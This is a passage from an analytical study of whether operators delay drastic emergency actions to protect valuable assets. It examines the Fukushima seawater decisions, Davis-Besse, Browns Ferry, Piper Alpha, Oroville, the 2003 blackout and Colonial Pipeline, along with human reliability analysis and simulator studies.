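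The inquiry published this account in December 2011, before it had interviewed Kan, and warned that the account might need revision. Its final report largely supports the account. According to *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, advice from the prime minister's office usually made little difference, because Yoshida had already reached much the same conclusion. On several occasions the advice conflicted with what TEPCO thought necessary, and TEPCO gave way. These included the seawater injection at Unit 1, although only TEPCO headquarters really gave way there.

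### Unit 3: a ready seawater line put aside

Concern for the equipment had a clearer effect at Unit 3 the next morning. Operators had shut down the reactor's last working injection pump at 02:42 on 13 March and then failed to lower the pressure enough for a replacement to work. When Yoshida learned of this at about 03:55, he immediately chose seawater and ordered a hose line from the pit and batteries to open a relief valve. Nobody at headquarters questioned the decision. The line was complete by about 07:00, but reactor pressure was still above 7 megapascals, and workers could not open the valve until the batteries were in place.

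At the prime minister's office, Kaieda, Madarame, a senior nuclear regulator and a TEPCO division director heard about these preparations. Someone pointed out that seawater would mean decommissioning the reactor. Others said that the station should use any fresh water first, and asked about the cisterns TEPCO had built after an earlier earthquake. They did not know whether Yoshida had chosen seawater because the fresh water had run out. The division director rang him to ask, and added that people at the prime minister's office thought he should use fresh water if he had any.

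The director was passing on a view, but Yoshida took it as the wish of the prime minister's office, including Kan himself. He told headquarters that he would switch to fresh water, and nobody objected. The crew set aside the finished seawater line and searched for cisterns under the debris in a high-radiation area.

The relief valve opened at about 09:08 and fresh water began to flow at 09:25. Yoshida knew that the fresh water would not last. At about 10:30, after Muto had advised him to consider seawater, he told his staff to prepare for a quick change to it. The fresh water ran out at about 12:20, but seawater did not start flowing until 13:12 because the crew had to rebuild the line.

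The inquiry concluded that the change of plan had probably not delayed the first injection, because the crew was still collecting and connecting batteries after it had finished the new line. But the change left the reactor without adequate injection for about 52 minutes and sent workers back into a dangerous area to repeat a job. The inquiry added in a footnote that the flow had not stopped completely, since a diesel pump was still running. It doubted that this pump achieved much, because its pressure was falling, its tank was running low and some outside pipes might have broken.

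Unit 3 comes closer than Unit 1 to passing the four-part test. Seawater injection was possible once the valve had opened, and Yoshida had already chosen it and had the authority to order it. The wish to avoid decommissioning helped to change his mind, but he changed it out of deference to the prime minister's office, and there is no evidence that he himself hoped to save the reactor. The inquiry does not identify who mentioned decommissioning, so it is unclear whether the concern came from the owner or the government.

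There is also some doubt about the second question, because Unit 3 did not strictly need seawater while fresh water was available. But using the harmless fresh water first could save the reactor only if it lasted until a permanent cooling system was working again. It lasted less than three hours, and Yoshida already expected to need seawater afterwards. In terms of the waiting rule, q was close to zero and the switch to fresh water had almost no option value.

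The reactor was probably worth less than the group in Tokyo assumed. Yoshida judged that the water had fallen to the top of the fuel at about 04:15, almost three hours before the seawater line was ready. Anyone still worried about decommissioning by then had an outdated idea of what they could save.

Hesitation would have been more natural the previous evening, because Unit 3 still had a working injection pump and much more to lose. The inquiry concluded that the station could and should have prepared fire engines then. The pump had brought reactor pressure below 1 megapascal. Just after the operators stopped it, the gauge read 0.58 megapascals, low enough for a fire engine to inject water without a relief valve being opened.

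Yoshida already thought that evening that he would have to use fire engines, but again no team saw the job as its own. Many of his staff preferred to restore power to the standby liquid control system, a small high-pressure pump that can inject water without depressurising the reactor. They saw depressurisation as a last resort because it might leave them with no way to refill the vessel. Using this system would also have kept salt out of the reactor, but the reasons they gave were about safety. The plan was still a poor one, because the system's tank held 15.5 tonnes, enough for about 37 minutes at the rate in the procedures, and the power was still off when Unit 3 exploded on 14 March.

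Some people at TEPCO told the inquiry that they did not trust fire engines because the water level in Unit 1 had hardly moved during hours of pumping. The inquiry called this reasoning completely irrational because the gauge was unreliable. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, another chapter of the Investigation Committee's final report, explains that each gauge compared the pressure of the water in the vessel with that of a column of water kept at a fixed height outside it. If heat boils away part of the outside column, the two pressures move closer together and the gauge reads too high, so an operator may think that the fuel is under water when it is not.

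### Unit 2: the remark about corrosion

Unit 2 was the only one of the three reactors that managers still hoped to use again, according to Reuters' *Japan video shows delay in using seawater to cool meltdown reactor*. The article describes video that TEPCO released in August 2012 under pressure from the media and the government. In a videoconference two days after the earthquake, an unidentified official at headquarters told Yoshida that using seawater too hastily would be wasteful because it would corrode the materials. Yoshida answered that fresh water was not an option and that looking for it would cause further delay.

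This is the most direct evidence for the Wall Street Journal's charge, because someone at headquarters argued for holding back seawater and cited the equipment as the reason. It also fits Omoto's defence better than anything at Unit 1 does, because Unit 2's own cooling system was still running on 13 March and managers could reasonably believe that its fuel, unlike Unit 1's, was intact.

Reuters concluded that TEPCO had hesitated at Unit 2 and that the video contradicted the company's final report, published two months earlier, which denied any delay. The exchange shows that an official wanted to wait, but it is less certain that anyone did wait because of him. Yoshida had ordered seawater preparations for Unit 2 just after noon on 13 March. His staff had batteries connected to a relief valve by about 13:10 and hoses in place by late afternoon. Reuters does not give the hour of the conversation,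 but notes that seawater was already going into Units 1 and 3, so the conversation must have taken place after 13:12. If so, the official was objecting to a decision Yoshida had already made, and Yoshida did not give in.

There were other reasons to leave the pump off that afternoon. The pit in front of Unit 3 was the only source of seawater, and its level was falling. Unit 3 had no other cooling, while Unit 2 still had its own pump, so the station put Unit 2 last. Headquarters knew about the shortage and accepted this order. Unit 2's pump also ran on steam from the reactor, so lowering the pressure for the fire engines could have stopped a working pump and left the reactor dependent on a supply that might run out.

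The crew struggled to find more water. They tried the water intakes, but the slope leading down to them had caved in. They lowered a pump into a discharge channel without success. Yoshida had them break open a shutter so that a fire engine could drain the flooded basement of Unit 4, partly because he hoped to find two missing operators there. The water was too far below the pump. At about 01:10 on 14 March, the fire engine supplying Unit 3 could no longer draw water from the pit. The crew found deeper pools among the debris and resumed injection into Unit 3 two hours later, but this left no water for Units 1 and 2.

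More fire engines arrived after 05:00. By about 09:00, two were pumping seawater from the quay to refill the pit, and the crew had laid another hose from the second engine to Unit 2. Two hours later Unit 3 exploded, injuring eleven people, and everyone working on the water supply had to take shelter. Shirouzu and colleagues reported that seawater injection at Unit 2 began that evening. The inquiry's final report lists Unit 2 among the cases in which TEPCO gave way to the prime minister's office, in this case over how to lower the pressure and inject water.

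For most of 13 March, then, the use of seawater at Unit 2 fails the test's second question because the reactor's own cooling still seemed to be working. On the morning of 14 March, it fails the first because there was not enough seawater, and then the explosion stopped the work. The official's remark is evidence of a motive for delay, but that motive is not known to have kept seawater out of the reactor at any time.

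Knowing who he was would help in judging how much weight to give the remark. A senior executive might have influenced later decisions in ways the clip does not show, whereas an engineer thinking aloud probably would not have. TEPCO altered some of the video to hide the speakers' identities, allowed only accredited journalists to watch it, and barred them from recording it. Newspapers complained about these limits at the time.

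Reuters also notes that four inquiries had published their final reports before the video came out. One of them, the Japanese parliament's commission, blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, regulators and TEPCO. That finding concerns the years before the earthquake, when stronger precautions might have protected the plant, and it could be correct even if no one delayed seawater injection to save a reactor.

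### Whether earlier seawater would have helped

At Unit 1, the decision about seawater came too late to save the core. The reactor lost its cooling at about 15:37 on 11 March. By 21:51 radiation in the reactor building was so high that Yoshida banned entry, and the inquiry thought it logical to conclude that the water had already fallen to the top of the fuel. From the pressure readings at 02:45 on 12 March, the inquiry inferred that much of the core had melted and that the vessel had openings in it. Some of the water that crews pumped in later may therefore have leaked out.

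Water injected on the evening of 11 March would have had a better chance of helping. The station had a fire engine available and several cisterns that each held 40 tonnes of fresh water. Its staff were already taking batteries out of vehicles to power instruments, and could have used batteries in the same way to open a relief valve. The inquiry believed that they could have injected water much earlier if they had understood that Unit 1's cooling system was not working. At that stage they could have cooled the reactor with fresh water, without sacrificing it, so the wish to protect it cannot explain why they didn't.

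It is uncertain how much this would have helped. The inquiry warned against hasty conclusions because it did not know exactly when the water could have arrived or what state the core would have been in. It said only that the damage might have progressed more slowly and that less radioactive material might have been released inside the reactor. It gave a similar warning about Unit 3.

The two kinds of delay can be roughly compared at Unit 3. The attempt to spare the reactor from salt deprived it of adequate injection for 52 minutes on the afternoon of 13 March, when the fuel had probably been uncovered for hours. The failure to prepare fire engines on the evening of 12 March did far more harm. It left the reactor without effective injection from 02:42 to 09:25 the next morning. That gap of 6 hours and 43 minutes was almost eight times as long and came when more of the core could still be saved.

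## Inquiries into other industrial emergencies

Most of the decisions about using seawater at Fukushima concerned reactors that were already badly damaged. In a 1985 emergency at an American plant, the reactor was still intact and the crew might have been minutes from a repair. The crew's supervisor told investigators why he had waited.

### Davis-Besse, 1985

Early on 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost all its feedwater, the water in the second circuit that takes heat from the reactor's coolant in vessels called steam generators. The next day, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed a team of four to investigate. The team's report, *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), reconstructs the half-hour emergency almost second by second.

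At 01:35 one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later. Two valves then closed when they should not have, cutting off the steam that drove the other pump. At 01:41 an operator tried to start the emergency pumps but pressed the wrong two buttons on a panel of ten, which isolated both steam generators from the emergency supply. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute. By then both emergency pumps had run too fast and shut down, and two valves had stuck shut.

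By 01:44 the crew had tried everything it could from the control room to restore feedwater. Four operators and the assistant shift supervisor hurried to locked compartments around the plant to reset the pumps and open the valves by hand.

Operators could start feed and bleed from the control room, but even if it worked, the plant would have had to close for days of cleaning. The emergency procedure required it once both steam generators were dry and had no feedwater, which happened at 01:48:51 according to the plant's records. The shift supervisor did not order it, although one of his operators suggested it twice and the operations superintendent told him by telephone to prepare for it if an emergency pump was not working within a minute. At 01:51:30 a small electric startup pump began to supply one steam generator, and at 01:53:22 the first emergency pump delivered a substantial flow.

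The delay therefore lasted 2 minutes and 39 seconds if the startup pump's flow counts as feedwater, and about four and a half minutes if it does not. The operator's advice may have come late in that period. He gave it when the coolant leaving the reactor reached 591°F, and the records for one of the two coolant loops show 588.6°F at 01:51:42 and 593.5°F at 01:53:00.

The supervisor said he had held back from feed and bleed, which he called "a pretty drastic step", because he wanted to wait until the procedures required it. He believed his colleagues were about to restore the feedwater. The investigators concluded that the prospect of a clean-up and a long shutdown also influenced him. He had practised the method in a simulator, trusted it, and would have used it if he had to.

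The procedures already required it, but apparently nobody in the control room fully realised this. A steam generator counted as dry if its water level was below 8 inches, or if its pressure was below 960 pounds per square inch and falling. The level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, which made 8 inches hard to read, and no instrument recorded the pressure over time. A computer display that could have shown both trends was already out of order when the emergency began.

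The investigators classed the delay as an operator error. They described a "natural reluctance" among operators to do anything that could cause a long shutdown, warned that crews at other plants might also hesitate, and called for precise instructions. They mainly criticized the plant's owner, Toledo Edison, for years of superficial maintenance. The NRC's 2008 training chapter *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater Event* still lists explaining why a supervisor may be reluctant to use feed and bleed as a learning objective.

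The delay was probably sensible by the waiting rule. Several people were working on separate ways to restore feedwater, so the chance of success within minutes was good. The crew and its managers thought they had 30 minutes before they had to act to keep the core covered, and feedwater returned about 12 minutes after the plant lost it. The plant was stable by about 02:00, without major damage or an abnormal release of radioactivity.

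However, the margin was thinner than the crew believed. In a draft study, the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, estimated that the core would begin to uncover at about 37 minutes if nobody acted. The company assumed a reactor at full power that had also lost its outside electricity. Every combination of measures that succeeded when started at 30 minutes included the startup pump. Starting feed and bleed at 30 minutes with the two makeup pumps alone only delayed the uncovering to more than an hour.

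Davis-Besse had taken the startup pump out of service in January. To start it, the assistant shift supervisor had to open four valves and install fuses in different parts of the plant. He did this in about four minutes, although colleagues who had walked through the task needed 15 to 20 minutes.

Waiting also made the fallback less effective. The high-pressure injection pumps could not push water into the reactor above about 1,830 pounds per square inch. The investigators estimated that about 20 minutes after the loss of feedwater, the coolant would have been hot enough to boil throughout the core if the pressure were lowered to that level.

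On the four-part test, feed and bleed was possible, and the supervisor had the authority to order it. It is doubtful whether he knew it was needed, because two colleagues had raised the idea but his instruments did not clearly show that the time had come. He delayed partly because of the plant's value and partly because he was confident in the repair. If the plant had been worthless, he would probably have acted a few minutes sooner. Davis-Besse is a partial case of reluctance, in which the delay was very short and caused no harm.

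### Browns Ferry, 1975

Staff at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama waited hours before allowing water on a fire, but there is much less evidence that they did so to protect the plant's value. At about 12:20 on 22 March 1975, workers checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. They tried to beat the fire out with a flashlight, then used rags and extinguishers. The fire brigade from the nearby town of Athens arrived at 13:45, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but the plant's staff considered water too risky and did not let the brigade use it.

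The fire burned for about seven and a half hours. It disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's, as NRC historian Tom Wellock recounts in the agency's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013). Operators found other ways to keep the core covered, and neither reactor suffered damage. Hoses finally put the fire out about six hours after the brigade arrived.

Water on live cables could have ruined equipment, electrocuted whoever held the hose, or caused short circuits that disabled the controls still keeping two reactors safe. The delay in using water shows reluctance to sacrifice assets only if it was meant to protect the equipment. A later NRC paper on fire regulations attributes the delay to a belief that electrical faults would be worse than the fire damage, but this could refer to faults affecting either the equipment or the controls.

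Wellock's history suggests that the concern was for the controls. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, feared that water would cause short circuits and disable backup safety systems, so it encouraged new plants to protect electrical areas with carbon dioxide instead. At Browns Ferry, the cable spreading room below the control room had a carbon dioxide system but no fire hoses or water pipes to supply them.

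Fire specialists outside the nuclear industry had favoured water since the late 1960s, even around electrical equipment, because it smothers and cools a fire quickly. Steel mills used it in their cable rooms. Fire insurance associations, whose standards aim to limit property damage, recommended it for nuclear plants. This is good evidence against a commercial explanation, because a manager who cared only about the plant's value and took the insurers' advice would have used water early.

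The Athens fire chief later said that he had recommended using water soon after seeing the fire, but that the plant superintendent had not accepted his advice. Peter Crane, who had just joined the NRC in 1975, recalled in a comment on Wellock's article that the chief finally threatened to go in alone with a hose. Crane wrote the comment 38 years after the fire and asked readers to correct him if he had misremembered.

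The superintendent had the authority to use water, and hoses were available. The case fails the second question of the test because he and his staff believed that water would make the danger worse. The chief had correctly told them that it would not, but much of their industry and its regulator had taught that it would. Any fear of electric shock would also have been a concern about safety.

*Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), one of the NRC review group's responses to the accident, concentrated on improving future fire protection. It recommended more specific guidance and a check of every operating plant against that guidance.

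### Piper Alpha, 1988

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, joined by pipelines to two others, Claymore and Tartan. At about 22:00 on 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on board. Claymore and Tartan kept pumping oil into a line they shared with Piper Alpha, and some of it flowed back through Piper's broken pipework and fed the fire. Claymore's crew could see the fire but did not stop oil production for about an hour.

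Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, criticised the managers of the connected platforms in his 1990 report for being poorly prepared for an emergency on another platform. He held that Claymore should have stopped its oil sooner. Claymore's manager had tried to reach Piper Alpha and had consulted the company onshore before he shut down. Stopping would have destroyed nothing, though the owners would have lost some production and had the trouble of restarting. Popular accounts say the managers kept pumping because a shutdown was so expensive.

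The technical blog moonmetrix attributes the delay on both platforms to lost communications. The first explosions had cut the links between them. This plausibly explains uncertainty in the first minutes, but it is a weaker explanation as the fire grew, because the managers could have stopped production without Piper's agreement. It is less clear whether Claymore's manager felt free to do so without approval from shore.

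A faster stop would probably not have saved the platform, because most of the fuel that destroyed it was already in the gas pipelines. The line from Tartan ruptured at about 22:20 and initially released about 3 tonnes of gas a second, according to IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*. A line to a third installation, MCP-01, ruptured at about 22:50, and the explosion destroyed a rescue boat, killing two of its crew and six men they had just pulled from the sea. Claymore's line ruptured at about 23:20.

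Stopping production could not have removed the danger, as Claymore's gas line shows. Sylvester-Evans (1990) explains in *Piper Alpha Lessons for Life Cycle Safety Management* that Piper's crew had filled the line with gas to about 1,000 pounds per square inch before changing how the platform operated on 3 July. The gas would have stayed there whatever Claymore did with its oil. Emptying a long pipeline safely takes hours, but the Tartan line lasted only about 20 minutes. According to the moonmetrix account, a quicker shutdown and release of pressure elsewhere would almost certainly not have averted the disaster.

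Of the 226 people on the platform, 61 survived, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*. The death toll was 167, including two rescuers. SPE's *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the quantity of gas in the three pipelines.

Nobody could have released the gas in time. Stopping the oil was possible, and the need to do so became clearer as the evening went on. It is unclear who had the authority to stop it, because Claymore's manager looked to the company onshore. The value of the lost production may have influenced him, but poor preparation and confusion about who should decide explain the evidence at least as well.

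Commercial pressure may have mattered more before the explosion. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that losing both of Piper's condensate pumps, which returned liquid from the gas to the oil export line, would have forced all three platforms to shut down. When one pump failed that night, the crew started the other, from which maintenance workers had removed a safety valve. The crew did not know the valve was missing, so even this decision fails the test's second question.

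Cullen criticized the permit system for maintenance work, which should have kept them informed. According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), he found that the platform's operator, Occidental, had taken the absence of bad reports as proof that the permits were being handled properly.

### Oroville Dam, 2017

At Oroville Dam in California, managers limited a danger to valuable equipment but created a larger danger for people downstream. Gates at the dam release flood water down the service spillway, a concrete chute. If the lake gets too high, water flows over the emergency spillway, a concrete weir, onto an unlined hillside.

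On 7 February 2017, part of the chute broke up while carrying about 52,500 cubic feet of water a second. A storm was about to bring much more water into the lake. The owner, the California Department of Water Resources, could keep using the broken chute, but the water would tear away more concrete and rock. Debris was already piling up in the river and raising the water near the power plant at the foot of the dam. Erosion also threatened the plant's transmission towers.

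On 10 February managers reduced the flow down the chute from about 65,000 cubic feet a second to about 55,000. The next morning the lake rose over the emergency spillway for the first time since the dam opened in 1968. The overflow reached about 12,500 cubic feet a second, far less than the designers had intended the spillway to carry, but it cut into the hillside so quickly that officials feared the weir would collapse.

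On the afternoon of 12 February the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave their homes. Managers then raised the flow down the chute to about 100,000 cubic feet a second, and within hours the lake had dropped below the weir, which held. The broken chute could carry nearly twice the flow managers had allowed for most of the previous two days, though they could not have been sure of that beforehand.

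An Independent Forensic Team of six engineers investigated the incident and reported in January 2018. The team found that managers had acted with good intentions but against the advice of engineers and geologists who had recognised how poor the rock below the weir was. The managers had limited the flow to protect the power plant from flooding, without properly considering the added risk of using the untested emergency spillway. The team blamed the incident as a whole on a long-standing failure by the department, its regulators and the dam industry to recognise weaknesses in the spillways.

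The department could have used the chute more, it had the authority to order this, and its own specialists had warned about the alternative. The answer to the fourth question is mixed. The power plant was a costly asset, but its turbines were also the main way to release water when the lake was too low for the spillway. Losing the plant could have made the dam harder to control for months, and the plant needed its transmission lines to run normally.

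A careful manager might have protected the plant even if it had earned no income, because it could still pass water. If it could neither earn income nor pass water, there would have been much less reason to reduce the flow on 10 February. Oroville is therefore the strongest of these cases as evidence that protecting an asset caused harm, but not as evidence that managers put income before safety. By the waiting rule, the managers' main error was to underestimate h, the danger of letting the lake rise.

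### The North American blackout of August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. The local power company, FirstEnergy, might have prevented it by cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio. Reluctance would be an easy explanation for why it did not, since the company would have lost sales and faced complaints.

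The joint US–Canada task force that investigated the blackout estimated in its final report of April 2004 that operators would have had to disconnect about 1,500 megawatts of customers' demand to prevent it. The blackout eventually interrupted about 61,800 megawatts, roughly forty times as much.

FirstEnergy's operators did not know they faced that choice. At 14:14 the alarm software in their control room failed without alerting them. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major transmission lines sagged into trees and switched off. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators' screens showed little sign of this, and no alarm sounded.

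Staff at neighbouring companies and at a nuclear power station did notice, and telephoned FirstEnergy about lost lines and abnormal voltages, but the operators at first discounted these reports because they did not match their own screens. No operator told the company's computer staff that the system was malfunctioning until about 15:42. At 16:06 another major line failed, and the blackout spread across the region within minutes.

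The operators therefore had at most about 24 minutes in which they might have both understood the problem and prevented the blackout. Even then they did not know how many customers they had to cut off, or where. The task force blamed poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, untrimmed trees and inadequate support from the organisations overseeing the regional grid.

Industry rules gave the operators the authority to disconnect customers, so the answer to the third question does not explain why nobody did. The second question is decisive. The control-room records and telephone calls show that, for most of the afternoon, the company was not putting its sales first. An investigator who knew only when the lines failed and that nobody disconnected customers might easily have concluded the opposite.

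Even better-informed operators might not have acted at once. The task force evidently thought fear of blame could delay them, since it recommended protecting operators from retaliation when they cut off customers under approved rules. It also recommended more equipment to disconnect customers automatically.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline quickly halted a valuable system after a cyberattack. The company carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Shortly before 05:00 on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's business network. A control-room supervisor ordered a halt, and by 06:10 staff had shut down the whole 5,500-mile pipeline.

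Joseph Blount, the chief executive, explained the decision to Congress in June. He said the company did not know how far the attackers had got and wanted to stop the malicious software from spreading to the equipment that controlled the pipeline. Staff who saw a danger had standing authority to stop work without asking him first.

The shutdown lasted about five days and caused fuel shortages and panic buying in several states. Colonial also paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, although it later restarted largely using its own backups. Blount defended both the shutdown and the payment.

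Most of the harm from the halt fell on others outside the company, including drivers and fuel stations. Ignoring that harm would have made a halt easier to order, which is the reverse of how ignoring external losses usually affects such decisions.

CNN reported at the time, citing people briefed on the matter, that the company had stopped the pipeline partly because its billing system was affected and it feared it could not charge customers correctly. If so, stopping was in the owner's financial interest. Even by Blount's account, the halt protected the pipeline as well as the public, and it destroyed no equipment.

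Congress did not conduct a full technical investigation of the decision, so his testimony is an interested party's account. The pipeline safety regulator did investigate the company's preparations. In 2022 it proposed a fine of nearly a million dollars, mostly for failing to plan properly for a manual shutdown and restart. It argued that this failure had contributed to the disruption.

Colonial's staff were able to halt the pipeline, and the supervisor had the authority to order it. It was uncertain whether a halt was needed, but the staff acted in little more than an hour, so there was no substantial delay for reluctance to explain. The losses from the halt were mostly temporary, so this one prompt decision is weak evidence of whether the company would have been as quick to destroy the pipeline.

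### The cases compared

The table includes two of the Fukushima decisions for comparison. "Delay" means the time during which someone might have acted but didn't, even if they had a good reason to wait.

| Case | Action | Delay | Possible? | Need known? | Authority? | Did the asset's value cause the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Feed and bleed | Under 5 minutes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
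| Browns Ferry | Water on the fire | About 6 hours | Yes | No, staff thought it dangerous | Yes | No good evidence |
| Piper Alpha | Stopping Claymore's oil | About an hour | Yes | Increasingly | Unclear | Possibly |
| Oroville | More water down the broken chute | About 2 days | Yes | Specialists had warned of the danger | Yes | Partly, mixed with safety |
| 2003 blackout | Cutting off customers | Up to 24 minutes after operators noticed a fault | Perhaps | No | Yes | No evidence |
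| Colonial | Shutting the pipeline | Little more than an hour | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | No |
| Fukushima Unit 1 | Seawater injection | About 7 hours from first order to injection | Not for most of that time | Yes | Yes | No good evidence |
| Fukushima Unit 3 | Keeping the seawater line ready | 52 minutes of inadequate injection | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Indirectly |

None of these cases has a clear yes to all four questions. Davis-Besse and Oroville come closest. The supervisor at Davis-Besse waited a few minutes for a repair that was likely to work, whereas the managers at Oroville relied on an alternative that their specialists distrusted, and thousands of families had to leave their homes.

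The length of a delay is also a poor guide to why people waited. Staff at Browns Ferry waited many times longer than the supervisor at Davis-Besse, but the evidence of reluctance is better at Davis-Besse because investigators asked him about a specific decision within days of it.

### What inquiries can miss

Official inquiries usually follow disasters, which makes hesitation look more common than it is. Suppose operators hesitate in 10% of emergencies, and hesitation raises the chance of disaster from 2% to 20%. In 1,000 emergencies, the 100 with hesitation would produce 20 disasters and the other 900 would produce 18. Investigators who studied only the disasters would find hesitation in 53% of them, more than five times the rate across all emergencies.

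These figures are invented, but the bias arises whenever hesitation makes disaster more likely. The investigators could be right about all 38 disasters and still know very little about how operators usually behave. A sample of six well-known cases is even worse, because writers on hesitation tend to choose cases that seem to show it, or striking exceptions like Colonial.

A better estimate would need a record of all emergencies in which operators had the option of sacrificing an asset, including those that ended without serious harm. Davis-Besse is useful partly because the regulator investigated it even though it was a near miss. If the pumps had started three minutes earlier, the procedure would not have required feed and bleed, and investigators might never have asked the supervisor why he hesitated to use it.

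Witnesses also have reasons to leave out a commercial motive. An operator who admits to protecting the company's income may lose their job or face legal trouble, and the company may face claims for damages. At Davis-Besse, some witnesses were interviewed with a supervisor or lawyer present, and staff worried that the NRC might recommend keeping the plant closed. One witness told investigators he felt more uncomfortable in the interview than he had in the pump room during the emergency.

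Witnesses' silence about money is weak evidence that money did not matter. It does not justify assuming that it did, because an innocent witness would give the same testimony. A recording made during the emergency of a manager asking how many days a clean-up would take would be stronger evidence than a denial several months later.

Hindsight affects the second question of the test most. Investigators at Davis-Besse could use computer records to find the exact second when both steam generators became dry. The supervisor had coarse gauges, alarms, people shouting and a telephone call. The NRC team knew this and criticised the instruments, but still called his decision an error under the procedure. Collins and colleagues warned that many things that seemed evident after the Browns Ferry fire had not been evident before it.

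Hindsight can also make a decision to wait look better than it was. The feedwater returned at Davis-Besse, so the supervisor's confidence now appears well founded. If the startup pump had failed and the stiff valves on the emergency pumps had taken another 20 minutes to open, the NRC might have reported the same decision as the cause of a meltdown.

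## Simulator studies and laboratory experiments

A simulator is the closest substitute for rerunning the Davis-Besse emergency to see how often the supervisor's confidence in the repair would have proved right. Researchers can put several crews through the same failure in a replica control room, time each one, and know throughout what is wrong with the plant. Psychologists simplify further by removing the plant and studying only the choice between a certain loss and a gamble.

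### How hesitation becomes a probability

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely operators are to fail at a required action, or to take it too late. Engineers put the results into risk models of whole plants, alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves.

For an urgent action, the analyst compares the time available before the action can no longer work with the time the crew needs to notice the problem, diagnose it, decide and act. Both times vary, because some failures develop faster than others and some crews are quicker. The chance of being late is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. This is hard to estimate, so the NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to collect experts' advice on how to do it.

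In an invented example, a crew has 30 minutes to start feed and bleed. Crews' times are normally distributed, with a mean of 18 minutes and a standard deviation of 6 minutes. The average margin of 12 minutes is two standard deviations, so about 2% of crews are late. If every crew hesitates for 6 minutes, the margin shrinks to one standard deviation and about 16% are late. If only one crew in five hesitates, about 5% of all crews are late.

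The time available may also be uncertain. If its standard deviation is 8 minutes, the combined standard deviation is √(6² + 8²), or 10 minutes. About 12% of crews are then late if none hesitate, and about 27% if they all do.

The calculation is the same whether the crew spent those 6 minutes hoping to save the plant or looking for a key. Analysts therefore also study what lengthens a decision, such as competing alarms, displays that are hard to read, unclear procedures, lack of practice and reluctance. Some methods treat reluctance as a separate factor.

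### Reluctance as a failure mode

In 2017 the NRC published IDHEAS (Integrated Human Event Analysis System), a method for reactors at power. It sorts the ways a crew can fail into 15 modes. In one of these, "Delay Implementation", the crew understands the state of the plant and knows what to do, but puts it off until it is too late to work. The NRC distinguishes this deliberate delay from missing a signal, and gives two possible causes. One is reluctance, in which the crew may hope to avoid an action because "the economic consequences are unfavorable". The other is that the crew may misjudge how much time it has.

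To choose a probability, the analyst follows a decision tree with three branches. The reluctance branch concerns last-ditch responses that make it harder to return the plant to full power. The NRC's examples are feed and bleed, injecting boron into a boiling-water reactor, and adding impure water, of which seawater would be an extreme case. Reluctance counts only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

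- Does the plant let operators use discretion over how quickly they carry out procedures?
- Does the response have a drawback, such as damage or a long shutdown?
- Does the crew believe that another remedy is about to work?

The next branch depends on whether the crew is likely to overestimate its margin, and the last on whether a further alarm would prompt it to act. The NRC notes that such an alarm may be less effective with a reluctant crew than with one that has misjudged the time.

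The question about another remedy is consistent with the waiting rule, in which an asset's value is a reason to wait only if something might save it. The question about discretion is less convincing, because an analyst may assume that crews are not reluctant if their plant's philosophy is to carry out procedures without delay. At Davis-Besse, the supervisor waited even though the procedure already required feed and bleed, so an analyst who relied on the plant's stated policy could easily have missed his reluctance.

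The method also counts a delay as a failure only if the response comes too late to work. It would score Davis-Besse as a success, even though the supervisor broke the procedure. A risk model can therefore show a low probability for this failure at a plant where crews often hesitate but usually have time to spare. Experts used their judgement to estimate a probability for each path through the tree.

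### Boron injection

When a boiling-water reactor should have shut down but its control rods have not gone in, crews use the standby liquid control system to pump a boron solution into the vessel and stop the chain reaction. The owner then has to clean out the boron before restarting, though it does not ruin the reactor. The crew can also try to drive the rods in one at a time by hand, which would avoid the cleanup. The supervisor at Davis-Besse likewise faced an action with a drawback and a tempting alternative.

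A crew may also inject boron late because it missed the signal to start. That signal is the temperature of the pool that receives the reactor's steam, and a crew busy with the rods may not check it often enough. The NRC uses boron injection as an example of this failure too. A crew that missed the signal and a crew that saw it and held off could inject equally late, but only the second would be reluctant.

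The NRC's guide includes the boron example, which shows that analysts considered such reluctance plausible. The guide does not report how many crews hesitated, so it is much weaker evidence than a simulator trial.

### Ten crews at Halden

The largest relevant trial took place in the research simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Dang, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes the trial as a test of methods of human reliability analysis. Teams of analysts predicted how crews would perform in simulated emergencies, and experienced crews then faced the same emergencies. Fourteen crews took part, but the researchers analysed only ten in the feedwater scenarios because of simulator problems.

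Liao, Forester and colleagues (2016) report the results in *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*. In the simpler version, the plant lost all its feedwater. The crew had to start feed and bleed once the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%, or once reactor pressure rose too high because of the lost cooling. All ten crews started by the time the steam generators were dry, so none counted as late.

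The researchers made the harder version misleading in two ways. One pump was still running, and crews could hope to use it by lowering the pressure in the steam generators, but it was too weak to deliver water before the generators dried out. Two of the three level gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the true level fell to zero, so a crew that trusted the gauges would never see the criterion met. Seven of the ten crews started feed and bleed late, all within 25 minutes of the steam generators drying out.

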